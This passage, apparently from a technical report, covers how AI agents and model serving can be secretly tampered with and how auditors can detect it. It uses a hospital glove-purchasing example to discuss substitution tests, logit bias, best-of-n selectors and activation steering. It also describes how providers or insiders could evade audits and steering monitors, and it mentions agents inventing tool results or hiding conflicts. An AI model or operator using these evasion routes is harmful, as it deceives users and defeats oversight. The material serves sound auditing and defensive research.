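Renewed approval works only if the reviewer can judge the change. A useful approval screen would show the old and new text side by side and reveal any invisible characters. For a tool that runs locally, it would also show the changed code. Pinning the Postmark package to an earlier version would have kept out the extra line, but pinning only its description would not have, unless the developer had also changed the description. *Weighing the Envelope* mentions TRUSTDESC, a proposal to generate descriptions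 from a tool's code instead of accepting the publisher's text.

### Signed results and second sources

A tool's publisher can sign each result together with the tool's name, the arguments of the call and the time. If a proxy then changes A's price, the signature no longer matches. Without the signed arguments and time, someone could pass off another product's genuine result as A's, or an old price as the current one. The same check would detect a signed result changed by a gateway, which can alter tool calls as well as results.

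Signatures also help when an agent invents a result. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) points out that users cannot see whether an agent called a tool and cannot reliably tell a real result from an invented one. A signed record would let them check. But a signature does not prove that the content is true, so a dishonest publisher can still sign a false price.

The hospital can check consequential facts, such as the price in a large order or the bank account for a payment, against a second source. In Yang and colleagues' tests, telling agents to verify tool results led them to adopt fewer false results with all three kinds of tool, and largely preserved accuracy when the results were correct. Agents sometimes notice a conflict without reporting it, so ordinary code should make the final comparison and stop the order if the prices differ.

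The second source must not depend on the first. Tao and Yin found that retrying helped when the proxy had falsified only one result, but that agents still adopted false answers after checking when the proxy kept interfering. If the proxy alters each result independently with probability q, the chance that it alters both the original and the check is q². This is about 6% for q = 0.25 but 100% for q = 1, and someone who always wants A to look expensive would choose q = 1. Asking A directly over a separate connection avoids this problem, but querying a second price service may not if both services get their prices from the same feed.

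Remote servers weaken several of these checks, because the hospital sees only the definitions and results that the publisher sends.

| Check | Tool running on the hospital's machine | Remote server |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned definition | Detects a changed description | Detects a changed description |
| Pinned code | Detects a changed program | Fails, because the hospital cannot see the code |
| Renewed approval | Reviewer can compare descriptions and code | Reviewer can compare only descriptions, and gets no warning if only the code changes |
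| Signed result | Detects changes after signing | Detects changes after signing, but not a false result from the publisher |
| Independent second source | Can expose a false result | Can expose a false result |

A remote publisher could therefore change its pricing code without changing any definition's hash or invalidating any signature. Clients often identify themselves to a remote server with an access token, so the publisher could also limit the change to chosen customers. The hospital therefore has to compare prices using its own account.

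## Model routing, silent substitution and the tests that detect it

The company that runs a model can change it without notice, just as the publisher of a remote tool can change its pricing code. The hospital's agent names a model in each request, but the text that comes back does not prove which weights the router selected.

### Why operators route requests

An operator can have honest reasons to use more than one model. A small model can answer a simple question at a fraction of the cost, so a router may estimate each request's difficulty and send only the hard ones to the large model. It may also send requests on dangerous subjects to a more cautious model. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a provider might reroute requests from a busy model to a less busy variant, such as one it has fine-tuned (trained further) on different data. Routing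 can also go wrong by accident. In 2025, an error at Anthropic sent some requests to the wrong servers.

OpenRouter is a current example of disclosed routing, a gateway to more than 500 models from over 60 companies, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). Several companies often serve the same open-weight model, and OpenRouter passes each request to one of them. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of unofficial resellers, excludes OpenRouter because the gateway discloses where it sends requests.

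Companies have been less open about changes to the models themselves. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) examined nine companies that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Only two disclosed a technique that could alter the answers. Together AI said it compressed models, and Fireworks AI said it reused stored answers to similar questions.

### Substitution under the audited model's name

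In silent substitution, a different model answers while the operator still advertises, and usually bills for, the audited one. The substitute may be a smaller model from the same family, a quantized copy (which needs less memory because it stores each weight in fewer bits, for example 8 or 4 instead of 16), or a fine-tuned copy. A fine-tuned copy is the most useful for a secret loyalty, because someone can train it to favour supplier C and otherwise behave like the original. Most research on substitution assumes that the provider wants to save money, so researchers have tested their methods mainly on cheaper models.

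A checksum of the stored weights cannot detect any of this, because the router can send requests to a second file while the audited file stays on the disk with the right hash. If the second file is a well-known cheaper model, it may even match its own published hash.

An operator can also substitute only some of the answers. The live system then gives answer y to request x with probability

R(y | x) = (1 − ε) P(y | x) + ε Q(y | x)

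where P describes the audited model, Q describes the substitute, and ε is the share of requests that the substitute handles. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, let this share depend on the prompt and on earlier requests, which turns ε into ε(x). Suppose the dishonest employee's glove rule now switches models instead of adding a sentence to the context. Then ε is 1 for glove requests from the 40 chosen hospitals and 0 for everything else, which averages out at 0.1% of the traffic.

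### How many queries an auditor needs

If the substitution happens at random, the chance that n queries all reach the audited model is (1 − ε)^n. For a 95% chance of receiving at least one substituted answer, the auditor therefore needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ε)

queries. With ε = 0.1%, that is 2,995. But if the condition that triggers the substitution never occurs in the audit, ε is zero for every query the auditor sends, and no number of queries is enough.

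Receiving a substituted answer is also much easier than recognizing one. The audited model recommends C 10% of the time and the substitute 60%, so a single recommendation of C is weak evidence of substitution. The auditor has to count recommendations and look for a rise in C's share. The table is for an auditor who knows the audited model's share exactly and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the 5% significance level.

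| Share of answers substituted | Queries for a 95% chance of receiving one | C's overall share | Queries to detect the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 15% | about 300 |
| 1% | 299 | 10.5% | about 29,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10.05% | about 2.8 million |

Each tenfold cut in ε multiplies the second column by about ten and the last column by about a hundred. An operator who substitutes rarely can therefore hide from any test that compares averages. The auditor's best response is to send queries for which ε is high. For example, twenty glove orders from one of the chosen hospitals would give the auditor more evidence than a million random requests would.

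### Unofficial resellers

Zhang and colleagues call services "shadow APIs" if they resell models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 where the models' developers don't offer them. The resellers use their own credentials and don't document where requests go. The researchers found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers, 116 of which had appeared at peer-reviewed conferences or in journals. Individuals who weren't clearly identified ran 15 of the 17, and four services had closed by the time of writing.

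The researchers then tested eight models at each of three popular services, for a total of 24 endpoints (addresses at which a service offers one model). They used LLMmap, a fingerprinting program that asks a set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. Two of the services sold a "GPT-5" that most closely matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, and the third sold a "GPT-4o-mini" that most closely matched Qwen2.5-7B.

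In a controlled trial with known models, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints. At that rate, false alarms would account for about one of the 11 failures. Saving money doesn't explain every failure. At one service, for example, the closest match for GPT-4o-mini was the more expensive GPT-4o. Such failures may be fingerprinting errors. Zhang and colleagues treat a match as support for substitution, not as proof.

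A correct fingerprint is also weak evidence of honest service. At all three services, the fingerprint of the model offered as Gemini 2.5 Flash most closely matched that of the genuine model. Yet the model answered only about 37% of the MedQA medical exam questions correctly through these services, compared with 83.8% through Google's own. At each of the three, its answers matched those from Google's service about 49.6% of the time. The similarity of the three results suggests a shared supplier or a shared fault, but the study could not establish the cause.

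Ordinary benchmarks can also miss a substitution when the two models score alike. Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.9% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, while the real GPT-4o-mini scored 44.6%. The gap was much wider on a harder mathematics test, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.3% and GPT-4o-mini scored 14.4%.

### Comparing two samples of answers

An auditor who doesn't know what the substitute is can use a two-sample test, which checks whether the live system's answers follow the same probabilities as answers from a trusted source. The auditor sends both the same prompts and measures a distance between the two sets of answers. To estimate how large that distance would be by chance, the auditor can mix the two sets, split them at random, measure the distance again, and repeat this a thousand times. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor rejects the hypothesis that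 the two sources are the same. The test raises a false alarm at most about 5% of the time. The test's power is the chance that it detects a real difference.

Gao and colleagues measure the distance with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 E[k(y, z)]

E means the average. The answers y and y′ come from P, z and z′ come from Q, and the kernel k measures how similar two answers are. The first two terms give the average similarity within each source, and the third gives the similarity between them. In the glove example, let k be 1 if two answers name the same supplier and 0 otherwise. The audited model chooses A, B and C with probabilities 60%, 30% and 10%, so two of its answers agree 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 46% of the time. The substitute chooses them with probabilities 30%, 10% and 60%, which also gives 46%. An answer from one agrees with an answer from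 the other 27% of the time. The MMD is therefore 0.46 + 0.46 − 2 × 0.27 = 0.38.

Partial substitution shrinks this number quickly, because the MMD between P and the mixture is ε² times the MMD between P and Q. If the substitute handles 10% of requests (ε = 0.1), the MMD falls from 0.38 to 0.0038, which random variation can easily hide.

For longer answers, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers have the same token or character. Their standard test uses 25 prompts with about ten answers each, or 250 queries, and the same number of answers from the reference. Its median power against quantized and watermarked models was 77.4%. It also detected a single pass of fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. This is encouraging for anyone looking for a disloyal copy, but careful training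 can reduce the traces. The models that Lamerton and Roger trained to promote a politician answered almost exactly like the originals in ordinary conversation.

The test is weaker when a service returns only text, because the auditor must compare characters instead of tokens. With text alone, it detected an 8-bit copy of a small Llama model 7% of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate.

Gao and colleagues also tested 31 live Llama endpoints, at less than $1 per audit. They accepted two versions of Meta's weights as legitimate and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. Eleven endpoints failed, including all of Perplexity's. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The test does not identify the cause of a failure. Perplexity's answers varied less than they should have, which a change in the sampler can cause.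 All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and that the company did not know about the research before publication.

### Ranking each answer

Zhu and colleagues propose a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the live system. The auditor sends the system 100 ordinary user prompts and generates 100 answers to each prompt with a trusted local copy of the model. The auditor then scores each answer by averaging the logarithms of its tokens' ranks in the local model's list of likely next tokens. The live answer's position is the fraction of local answers it outscores, so an answer that scores higher than 83 of the 100 has a position of 0.83.

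If the two models are the same, the positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about a tenth fall below 0.1 and about half below 0.5. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard one in statistics, measures how far the 100 positions depart from that pattern.

Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power over substitution rates from 0 to 100%. For 4-bit copies of three models, the average was between 0.39 and 0.64, higher than MMD's with the same number of queries. For 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral, it was 0.05, which is what false alarms alone would produce. The test did best, at 0.86 to 0.90, when the researchers used a hidden system prompt to tell the model to ignore its safety rules.

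The ranking test uses each prompt only once and takes its prompts from real conversations, so a provider would find it hard to pick out the audit. It also tolerates some harmless differences better than the MMD test. At one live Mistral endpoint, the MMD test raised an alarm every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. After the researchers put the space back, the MMD test's power dropped to 0.21, close to the ranking test's 0.19. The ranking test requires the model's weights, which rules out closed models such as Claude. The MMD test can instead use answers from the official service, or earlier answers from the service being tested, as its reference.

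### Comparing log-probabilities

Some services return each token with the logarithm of its probability and the log-probabilities of the most likely alternatives. These values carry far more information than the text alone. For example, two models may both choose supplier A when one gave it a probability of 60% and the other 55%.

The obvious test for substitution is to run the same prompt on a trusted copy of the model and compare the numerical outputs. Cai and colleagues found that even identical weights give slightly different outputs on different graphics chips or with different serving software. On a live service, other customers' requests in the same batch can also affect the outputs.

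Chauvin and colleagues deal with this by averaging. They send the single letter "x" as the prompt, request one token, and repeat this ten times. For each token in the returned lists, they compute the average log-probability, and they do the same for the comparison sample, which can come from the same endpoint at an earlier date. The test statistic is the average difference between the two:

S = (1/m) × Σ |a_i − b_i|

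Here m is the number of different tokens, and a_i and b_i are the two averages for token i. Shuffling the samples shows how large S would be by chance.

In tests on 290 altered versions of five small models, this method gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one 91.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for the MMD test. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning, but all the methods performed poorly on LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights. Checking one endpoint every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the MMD test.

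At that price, Chauvin and colleagues could monitor 189 live endpoints hourly for more than four months. They identified, for example, nine likely changes across 14 endpoints at Fireworks and 11 across 71 at Chutes. The method does not distinguish a new model from new software or hardware. If an endpoint is compared only with its own past, the method will also miss a substitution made before monitoring began.

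The other difficulty is access to log-probabilities. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter returned them, and Anthropic's service returned none when Cai and colleagues compared providers in March 2025. A provider that wanted to evade this test could stop returning them, or it could recognize a steady stream of requests that contain only the letter "x" and send those to the genuine model.

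### Comparing choices of tools

When an agent's model calls a tool, some services return only the call, without any accompanying text. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests which tools a model prefers. Each of its 20 test situations offers several tools that do the same job, such as Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo for sending an email, and a request that doesn't favour any of them. The auditor runs each situation 50 times on the suspect endpoint and 50 times on a trusted one, with the tools in random order, and compares how often the model chose each tool. The 1,000 queries per endpoint cost less than $1. For a closed model sold by a reseller, the developer's own service can be the trusted endpoint.

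The test distinguished all 630 pairs of models drawn from a set of 36 open-weight models, and raised no false alarm when comparing a model with itself. The MMD and ranking tests also distinguished every pair. AgentProv's main advantage appears when an honest provider adds its own system prompt. To measure this, Wang and colleagues changed only the system message on five models. The table shows how many of the five each test wrongly identified as a different model.

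| System message | MMD test | Ranking test | Adapted LLMmap | AgentProv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One blank space | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Total out of 15 | 10 | 8 | 3 | 1 |

A single blank space was enough to make the MMD test falsely indicate that a provider had swapped the model. A system prompt changes the wording of many answers, but it rarely changes which email program the model picks.

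These alarms are false if the auditor only wants to know whether the weights are the right ones. For a hospital that wants to know whether anyone has altered its agent, an alarm over an undisclosed system prompt is correct. But AgentProv might pass a system with a hidden sentence in favour of supplier C, because that sentence would hardly affect the choice between two calendars. An auditor worried about both the weights and other changes could run both kinds of test. If only the text test raises an alarm, the context or the sampler is a likelier cause than a swapped model.

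Wang and colleagues also used a simpler check for hidden prompts. Services report how many input tokens they have processed, and an auditor can count the tokens in the same message locally, using the model's official format. If the reported count is consistently higher, the service has added something. Of 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, 44% deviated from the official format. The check costs almost nothing, but it relies on the provider to report the count accurately.

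A provider can evade AgentProv fairly easily by substituting the model on only some requests. When GPT-4o-mini stood in for GPT-4o, the test detected the substitution at 60% of requests but not at 50%. The published distances follow the ε² rule closely. In units of 0.00001, the distance was 6.7 under full substitution and 0.75 under none, since two samples from the same model always differ a little. For 60% substitution, the rule gives 0.75 + 0.6² × (6.7 − 0.75) = 2.9, which matches the measured distance. The perfect score on the 630 pairs therefore applies only to a provider who replaces the model on every request.

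### Looking for individual odd answers

*API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tests for partial substitution by counting answers that the audited model would be unlikely to write. A second model adds a few such answers, while a provider's system prompt or temperature setting shifts all the answers a little, so the method corrects for this general shift before counting.

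The auditor runs the audited model locally over each answer and computes how surprising each token is, which means minus the logarithm of its probability. The model's probabilities also determine how much surprise to expect on average, and how much that should vary. Each answer then gets a score:

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

A typical answer scores near 0. The auditor adjusts the temperature in the calculation until the scores across the batch sum to about 0, then counts the answers that still score above 3. The endpoint fails if that count exceeds a threshold. The auditor sets the threshold by running the audited model in 16 to 19 configurations that an honest provider might use.

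The method detected a 10% substitution rate at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, with 200 requests and API charges below $0.16. It wrongly flagged at most 6.9% of audits at each of 26 endpoints that the researchers classed as honest. When they recalibrated the MMD and ranking tests to accept the same range of honest configurations, neither test detected 10% substitution at all. This comparison used the preprint's own adaptations of those tests, so an independent one would be useful.

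The method's detection rate can depend on where the substitute model is hosted. In one test, Qwen3.6-27B, an older release, replaced Qwen3.8-27B in 10% of answers to normally worded requests with default settings. The method detected the substitution 69% of the time when the substitute's answers came from one provider, but never when they came from the developer's own platform, even with 400 requests.

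A loyal copy could also pass because its individual answers are not odd enough. In the glove example, the audited model names C 10% of the time, so the surprise of naming C is −ln(0.1) = 2.30. The expected surprise is 0.90 and the standard deviation is 0.56, so the score is (2.30 − 0.90) / 0.56 = 2.5. The method would not count that answer, however often the copy gave it, because C is a plausible answer for the audited model and only its frequency has changed.

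### A provider who tries to avoid detection

Cai and colleagues studied providers that try to hide a model substitution, and found that quantization alone defeats several tests. They trained text classifiers to tell the answers of four models from those of 8-bit copies, and the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than chance. The same kind of classifier can tell entirely different models apart with about 98% accuracy. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its 8-bit copy 77.8%. If the provider keeps its temperature setting secret, a different temperature could also explain a gap this small.

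Asking a model for its name is also easy to defeat. When the researchers added one line to the system prompt telling Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models that they were Meta's LLaMA, identification by name became much less accurate. Comparing answers for an exact match fails even without deception. The researchers removed randomness by always selecting the most likely token, but none of 100 answers from live services exactly matched the local model's answer.

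Randomly mixing a substitute model's answers with the original's makes the substitution harder for statistical tests to detect. When an 8-bit copy supplied 20% of a large Llama model's answers, the power of the MMD test dropped to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate. The distance the test measures scales with ε², the square of the substituted fraction, so 20% substitution leaves only 4% of the original distance.

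A provider can evade detection more effectively by recognizing the audit. It can keep a list of benchmark questions and common test prompts, send anything similar to the genuine model, and let the substitute answer everyone else. The auditor then tests a model that ordinary customers rarely reach. To study a provider who prepares for particular probes, Wang and colleagues trained a small model to copy a larger one's choices of tools. The small model passed on situations it had trained on but failed on new ones. An auditor can thus gain some protection by keeping test questions private and replacing them often.

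The conference version of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* concludes that software-only methods are "fundamentally unreliable" and recommends trusted hardware. It also concludes that natural variation in log-probabilities defeats the methods that rely on them. Chauvin and colleagues' results suggest this last claim is too strong, because averaging removes much of the variation. *API-TAIL* likewise shows that an auditor can often detect a careless provider who substitutes a tenth of the answers. The conclusion about software-only methods still seems right for a provider who adapts. In the partial-substitution experiments described here, the substitute model answered a random selection of requests, which is easier to detect than a substitute that answers only chosen customers.

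The best defence against recognition is to test answers that customers received in ordinary work, when there was no audit for the provider to recognize. The ranking test and API-TAIL need only one live answer per prompt, so an auditor who has the weights could apply either to a hospital's real requests if the hospital has kept the full context. The auditor can also group the answers by subject, which raises ε from 0.1% to 100% for glove orders at an affected hospital. But testing 50 subjects separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, would produce two or three false alarms on average. The auditor therefore needs a stricter threshold for each subject, which requires more answers per subject.

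For a closed model, two hospitals could send the same set of glove requests through their own accounts and run a two-sample test, using one hospital's answers as the reference for the other's. This requires neither the weights nor the provider's cooperation, and it is aimed at tampering that affects only selected customers, which an audit from a new account cannot detect. The test works only if exactly one of the two hospitals is on the employee's list. With 40 of 2,000 hospitals on the list, only about 4% of random pairs would qualify, so a larger group would have to take part.

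## Sampling code: changing which words are chosen

Even when a request reaches the audited weights, the model only computes how likely each possible next token is, and other code chooses one. Gim and Zhong (2025) explain in *Serve Programs, Not Prompts* that current serving systems build this token-by-token loop into their core and let customers adjust only a few settings. Customers also rarely see the full list of probabilities. GPT-4's vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, so each list takes up about 200 kilobytes, and a 500-token answer would produce about 100 megabytes of them. Someone who controls the serving code can therefore change how it picks words, while customers usually see only the words.

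### From scores to words

The model gives each token i a score z_i, called a logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is again the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In the glove example, suppliers A, B and C have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at T = 1. Raising T to 2 changes them to 47%, 33% and 19%. Changing an ordinary setting can thus almost double C's probability, but it also makes the rest of the answer more erratic.

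Most samplers also discard unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The sampler then rescales the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1. With k = 2 or p = 0.9, the purchasing agent would never name C, and would choose A 67% of the time and B 33%. An altered or faulty filter can also remove a token it should keep. Removing A, for example, would raise the probability of B to 75% and C to 25%.

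Logit bias is a number b that the serving code adds to a chosen token's score before the softmax. It has legitimate uses. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) treats it as a parameter of commercial interfaces, and mentions that researchers have used it to constrain a model's output and to imitate fine-tuning. At T = 1, it multiplies the token's odds by e^b:

p′ / (1 − p′) = e^b × p / (1 − p)

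A token with a probability of 5% has odds of about 0.053. A bias of b = 0.2 multiplies those odds by 1.22 and raises the probability to about 6%. A bias of b = 2 multiplies them by 7.4 and raises the probability to 28%. An altered sampler could apply such a bias without the customer requesting it, and only for chosen accounts.

### Small shifts in a long answer

Suppose the model is equally likely to describe C's gloves as "reliable" or "adequate". A bias of 0.2 towards "reliable" raises its probability from 50% to 55%, which hardly anyone would notice. But a long supplier comparison might contain 25 such choices between a warmer and a cooler word. The same bias in each choice raises the chance that the warmer words are in the majority from 50% to about 69%, or to about 84% with 101 choices. This calculation treats the choices as independent, but in practice each choice also depends on the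 text already written, so early praise can make later praise more likely.

In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) tested a bias on many words at once. They scored each token by how typical it was of simple, intermediate or advanced English. At each step, their code took the model's 100 most probable tokens and added a constant to the logits of the half most typical of the target level. They used Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite news articles, and GPT-4o judged the results. The text reached the intended level 65% of the time with a bias of 1.0 and 85% of the time with a bias of 1.5. Asking for the level in the prompt worked only 37% of the time, close to chance, but this comparison favors the biasing method because the researchers used a version of Llama without instruction training. Three human readers recognized the intended level in 63–78% of texts, depending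 on the level.

Larger biases of 2.0 and 2.5 worked less well, because the sampler began to pick words that didn't fit the context. This limits how large a bias someone can use if they want to stay hidden. The result also depends on the word scores, since accuracy on simple texts fell from 92% to 10% when the researchers used the scores for another reading level. An and colleagues acknowledge that the same method could promote a harmful quality as easily as a useful one. But reading level affects almost every sentence, so their results don't show how well the method would work for something as specific as one supplier's reputation.

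### Choosing among several drafts

Someone can also favour C without changing any score or setting, by having the system write several answers and show one that suits C. Many operators legitimately generate several drafts and return the one that a quality check rates highest, a method called best-of-n. Someone tampering with such a system only has to secretly change the standard used to choose among the drafts.

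If a share q of the model's honest answers favour C, the chance that at least one of n drafts does so is

1 − (1 − q)^n

With q = 10% and eight drafts, the selector can therefore raise C's share from 10% to 57%. It could also keep requesting drafts until one favours C. In the glove example, this would take ten drafts on average and recommend C every time. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) analyses this kind of repeated sampling.

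The audited model produced every answer the hospital sees, using the approved prompt and settings. A test that examines one answer at a time would therefore find almost no sign of tampering. The answer is fluent, the model gives it a normal probability, and recomputing it from a log would confirm that it is genuine unless the log also recorded the rejected drafts.

A single answer in favour of C is 5.7 times as likely with the selector as without it (57% against 10%). An auditor who initially put the chance of such a selector at 1% should raise it to about 5% after seeing one such answer. A selector choosing among eight drafts can make any particular answer at most eight times as likely.

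The effect on the choice can still be large. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* proves this for a selector that ranks all drafts by some score. According to *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024), the winning draft beats an ordinary answer n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 89% for eight drafts. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of how much more likely each shown answer has become, is at most

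log n − (n − 1)/n

For eight drafts this is 1.2, equivalent to a typical factor of about 3.3.

An auditor can detect the selector only by counting choices over many comparable answers. In twenty glove requests, the agent would choose C about eleven times instead of two. The auditor needs to know how often the untampered model chooses C, for example from a trusted copy, and can then use the statistical tests that detect substituted models. When a hospital signs a five-year supply contract on the agent's advice, there is only one answer to examine, so an auditor would have to pool similar decisions from many hospitals.

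Extra drafts also take computing time, so an auditor inside the company could compare the number of tokens the servers generate with the number they deliver to customers. This works best against a selector that acts on all requests. If it acts on only 0.1% of the traffic, as in the glove example, seven extra drafts per request add about 0.7% to the total, which legitimate uses of best-of-n could easily hide.

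*Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) proposes an auction in which a platform generates several replies and advertisers report how much each is worth to them. If the replies come from the platform's ordinary model, the platform shows reply j with probability proportional to exp(r_j / τ), where r_j is the reply's total value to the advertisers. A larger τ keeps the result closer to what the ordinary model would have written. The auction needs no access to the weights. The paper does not suggest that any company secretly uses such a selector, but the same code would serve a secret principal if nobody disclosed it.

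Soumalias and colleagues also found that the method is limited because an ordinary model rarely mentions particular brands, so its drafts give the selector little to choose from. If only 0.1% of honest answers favoured C, eight drafts would raise its share to just 0.8%. The researchers therefore generate drafts with a model given descriptions of the advertisers in its context. In a secret version, a full log of the context could reveal those descriptions.

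### Steering the model while it runs

Serving code can also interfere before the model has computed its scores. In activation steering, it adds a vector v to the model's internal state H at some layer:

H ← H + αv

The number α sets the strength. To make v, researchers often average the model's internal state over texts with a particular trait and subtract the average over texts without it. Removing the extra line of code restores the original behaviour.

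Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, used this method to change political answers. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a questionnaire of 62 political statements and worded the request for its opinion in 11 ways. By changing the output of a quarter of the model's attention heads (components that combine information from different parts of the text), they could move its English answers to the left or right with all 11 wordings. The vectors came from English texts but also worked in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

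The technique had side effects in some languages. When the researchers pushed the Turkish answers in a liberal direction, the average count of unusable responses rose from 0.6 to 32.8, whereas in English it stayed below 1.5. A tamperer who tested only in English would miss this, but Turkish users would probably notice it. Gurgurov and colleagues warn that someone could use the technique to promote an ideology without users knowing.

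Steering can also target a single neuron. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, changed the activation of one neuron out of about 295,000 in Qwen3.5-4B, a small model playing a character who texts a friend. Their code pushed the character's tone toward "cool" or "warm" and switched direction between messages. Three language models rated the replies without being told which ones had been steered. They judged that 18 to 21 of the 24 planned mood changes went in the planned direction, compared with 7 to 9 when the code pushed a random neuron. A human reviewer who compared pairs of replies often saw no difference.

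This is a small study of one character, and the effect was weaker when the model did ordinary assistant tasks. The steered character also became less coherent and sometimes refused to do simple arithmetic. But the experiment shows that code can turn steering on and off during a conversation, which would let a tamperer confine it to messages about gloves.

*LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (Yun, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a commercial version. The platform finds neurons associated with each brand and amplifies them for advertisers who pay, without changing the user's prompt. Amplifying more neurons makes the brand more prominent in the answer, so the platform can sell the effect by the neuron. Its pricing counts damage to answer quality as a cost.

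Companies that use steering openly may also get their vectors from outsiders. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) shows that tampering with a shared vector bypasses audits of the weights.

Steering is less dependable than these examples may suggest. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) cites studies in which the effect varied greatly between behaviours and was sometimes the opposite of the one intended. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) adds that the effect can depend on the wording of the prompt and the layer that the code changes. This unreliability gives users only some protection, since an insider can test many vectors and deploy one that works.

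### Can a model notice that someone is steering it?

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could detect steering. He told them that researchers might inject a "thought", added a vector for a concept, and asked whether they noticed anything. At the best layer and steering strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives their false-alarm rate as roughly zero.

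If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of detecting the steering, a model asked ten times would detect it at least once 89% of the time. But the attempts may not be independent, because a model could repeatedly miss the same vector. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable.

Training makes models much better at detecting steering. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) tested seven open-weight models. Before training, the models noticed injected concepts 0–8% of the time. After training on 500 other concepts, they noticed them 43–96% of the time, with no false alarms on unsteered inputs in the main test. The trained models still missed weak injections, and almost always missed vectors whose directions were unlike those used in training. An insider who knew how a model had learned to detect steering could look for a direction it fails to detect.

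Noticing the steering also didn't help the models resist it. Rivera and Africa steered five models towards wrong answers to factual questions, and the trained versions gave the wrong answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals. This was partly because the originals often produced nonsense under strong steering, while the trained models stayed fluent. Training also lowered one model's score on a school mathematics test from 83% to 13%, although the researchers could recover part of the loss by weakening the added weights.

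Other work questions what such an alarm means. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that open models often noticed an injection but named the wrong concept. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) examines whether models represent their own internal state or merely react to something irregular and report it. Such a reaction would still be useful to an auditor, but it would not identify the cause, since an odd input might set off the same alarm as an altered server.

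Reading the model's internal state may work better than asking it. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found signs of injected vectors in an open model's middle layers, but these signs weakened in the last layers, before the model produced its answer. A monitor on the middle layers could use these signs, but it would run on the same server as the steering code, and an insider who controls that server could disable it. The insider could also stop steering whenever a user asks about it. An auditor therefore needs to check the serving code independently, either by comparing it with an approved version or by recomputing its outputs elsewhere.

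### Anthropic's bugs of August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September 2025, describes three accidental faults in the infrastructure that served Claude. The company said that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

| Fault | Began (2025) | Models affected | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Fix deployed 4 September, complete on all platforms by 18 September |
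| Servers gave unlikely tokens a high probability | 25 August | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 to 28 August, Sonnet 4 to 2 September | Rolled back 2 September |
| Top-k returned wrong tokens | 25 or 26 August (the post gives both) | Haiku 3.5, possibly some of Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Rolled back for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, for Opus 3 on 12 September, and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution |

The first fault was in the router, which sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for a new context window of one million tokens. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers increased the misrouting, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests were affected. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more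 than others, because the router tended to send follow-up messages to the same server. The misrouted share was much lower on other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

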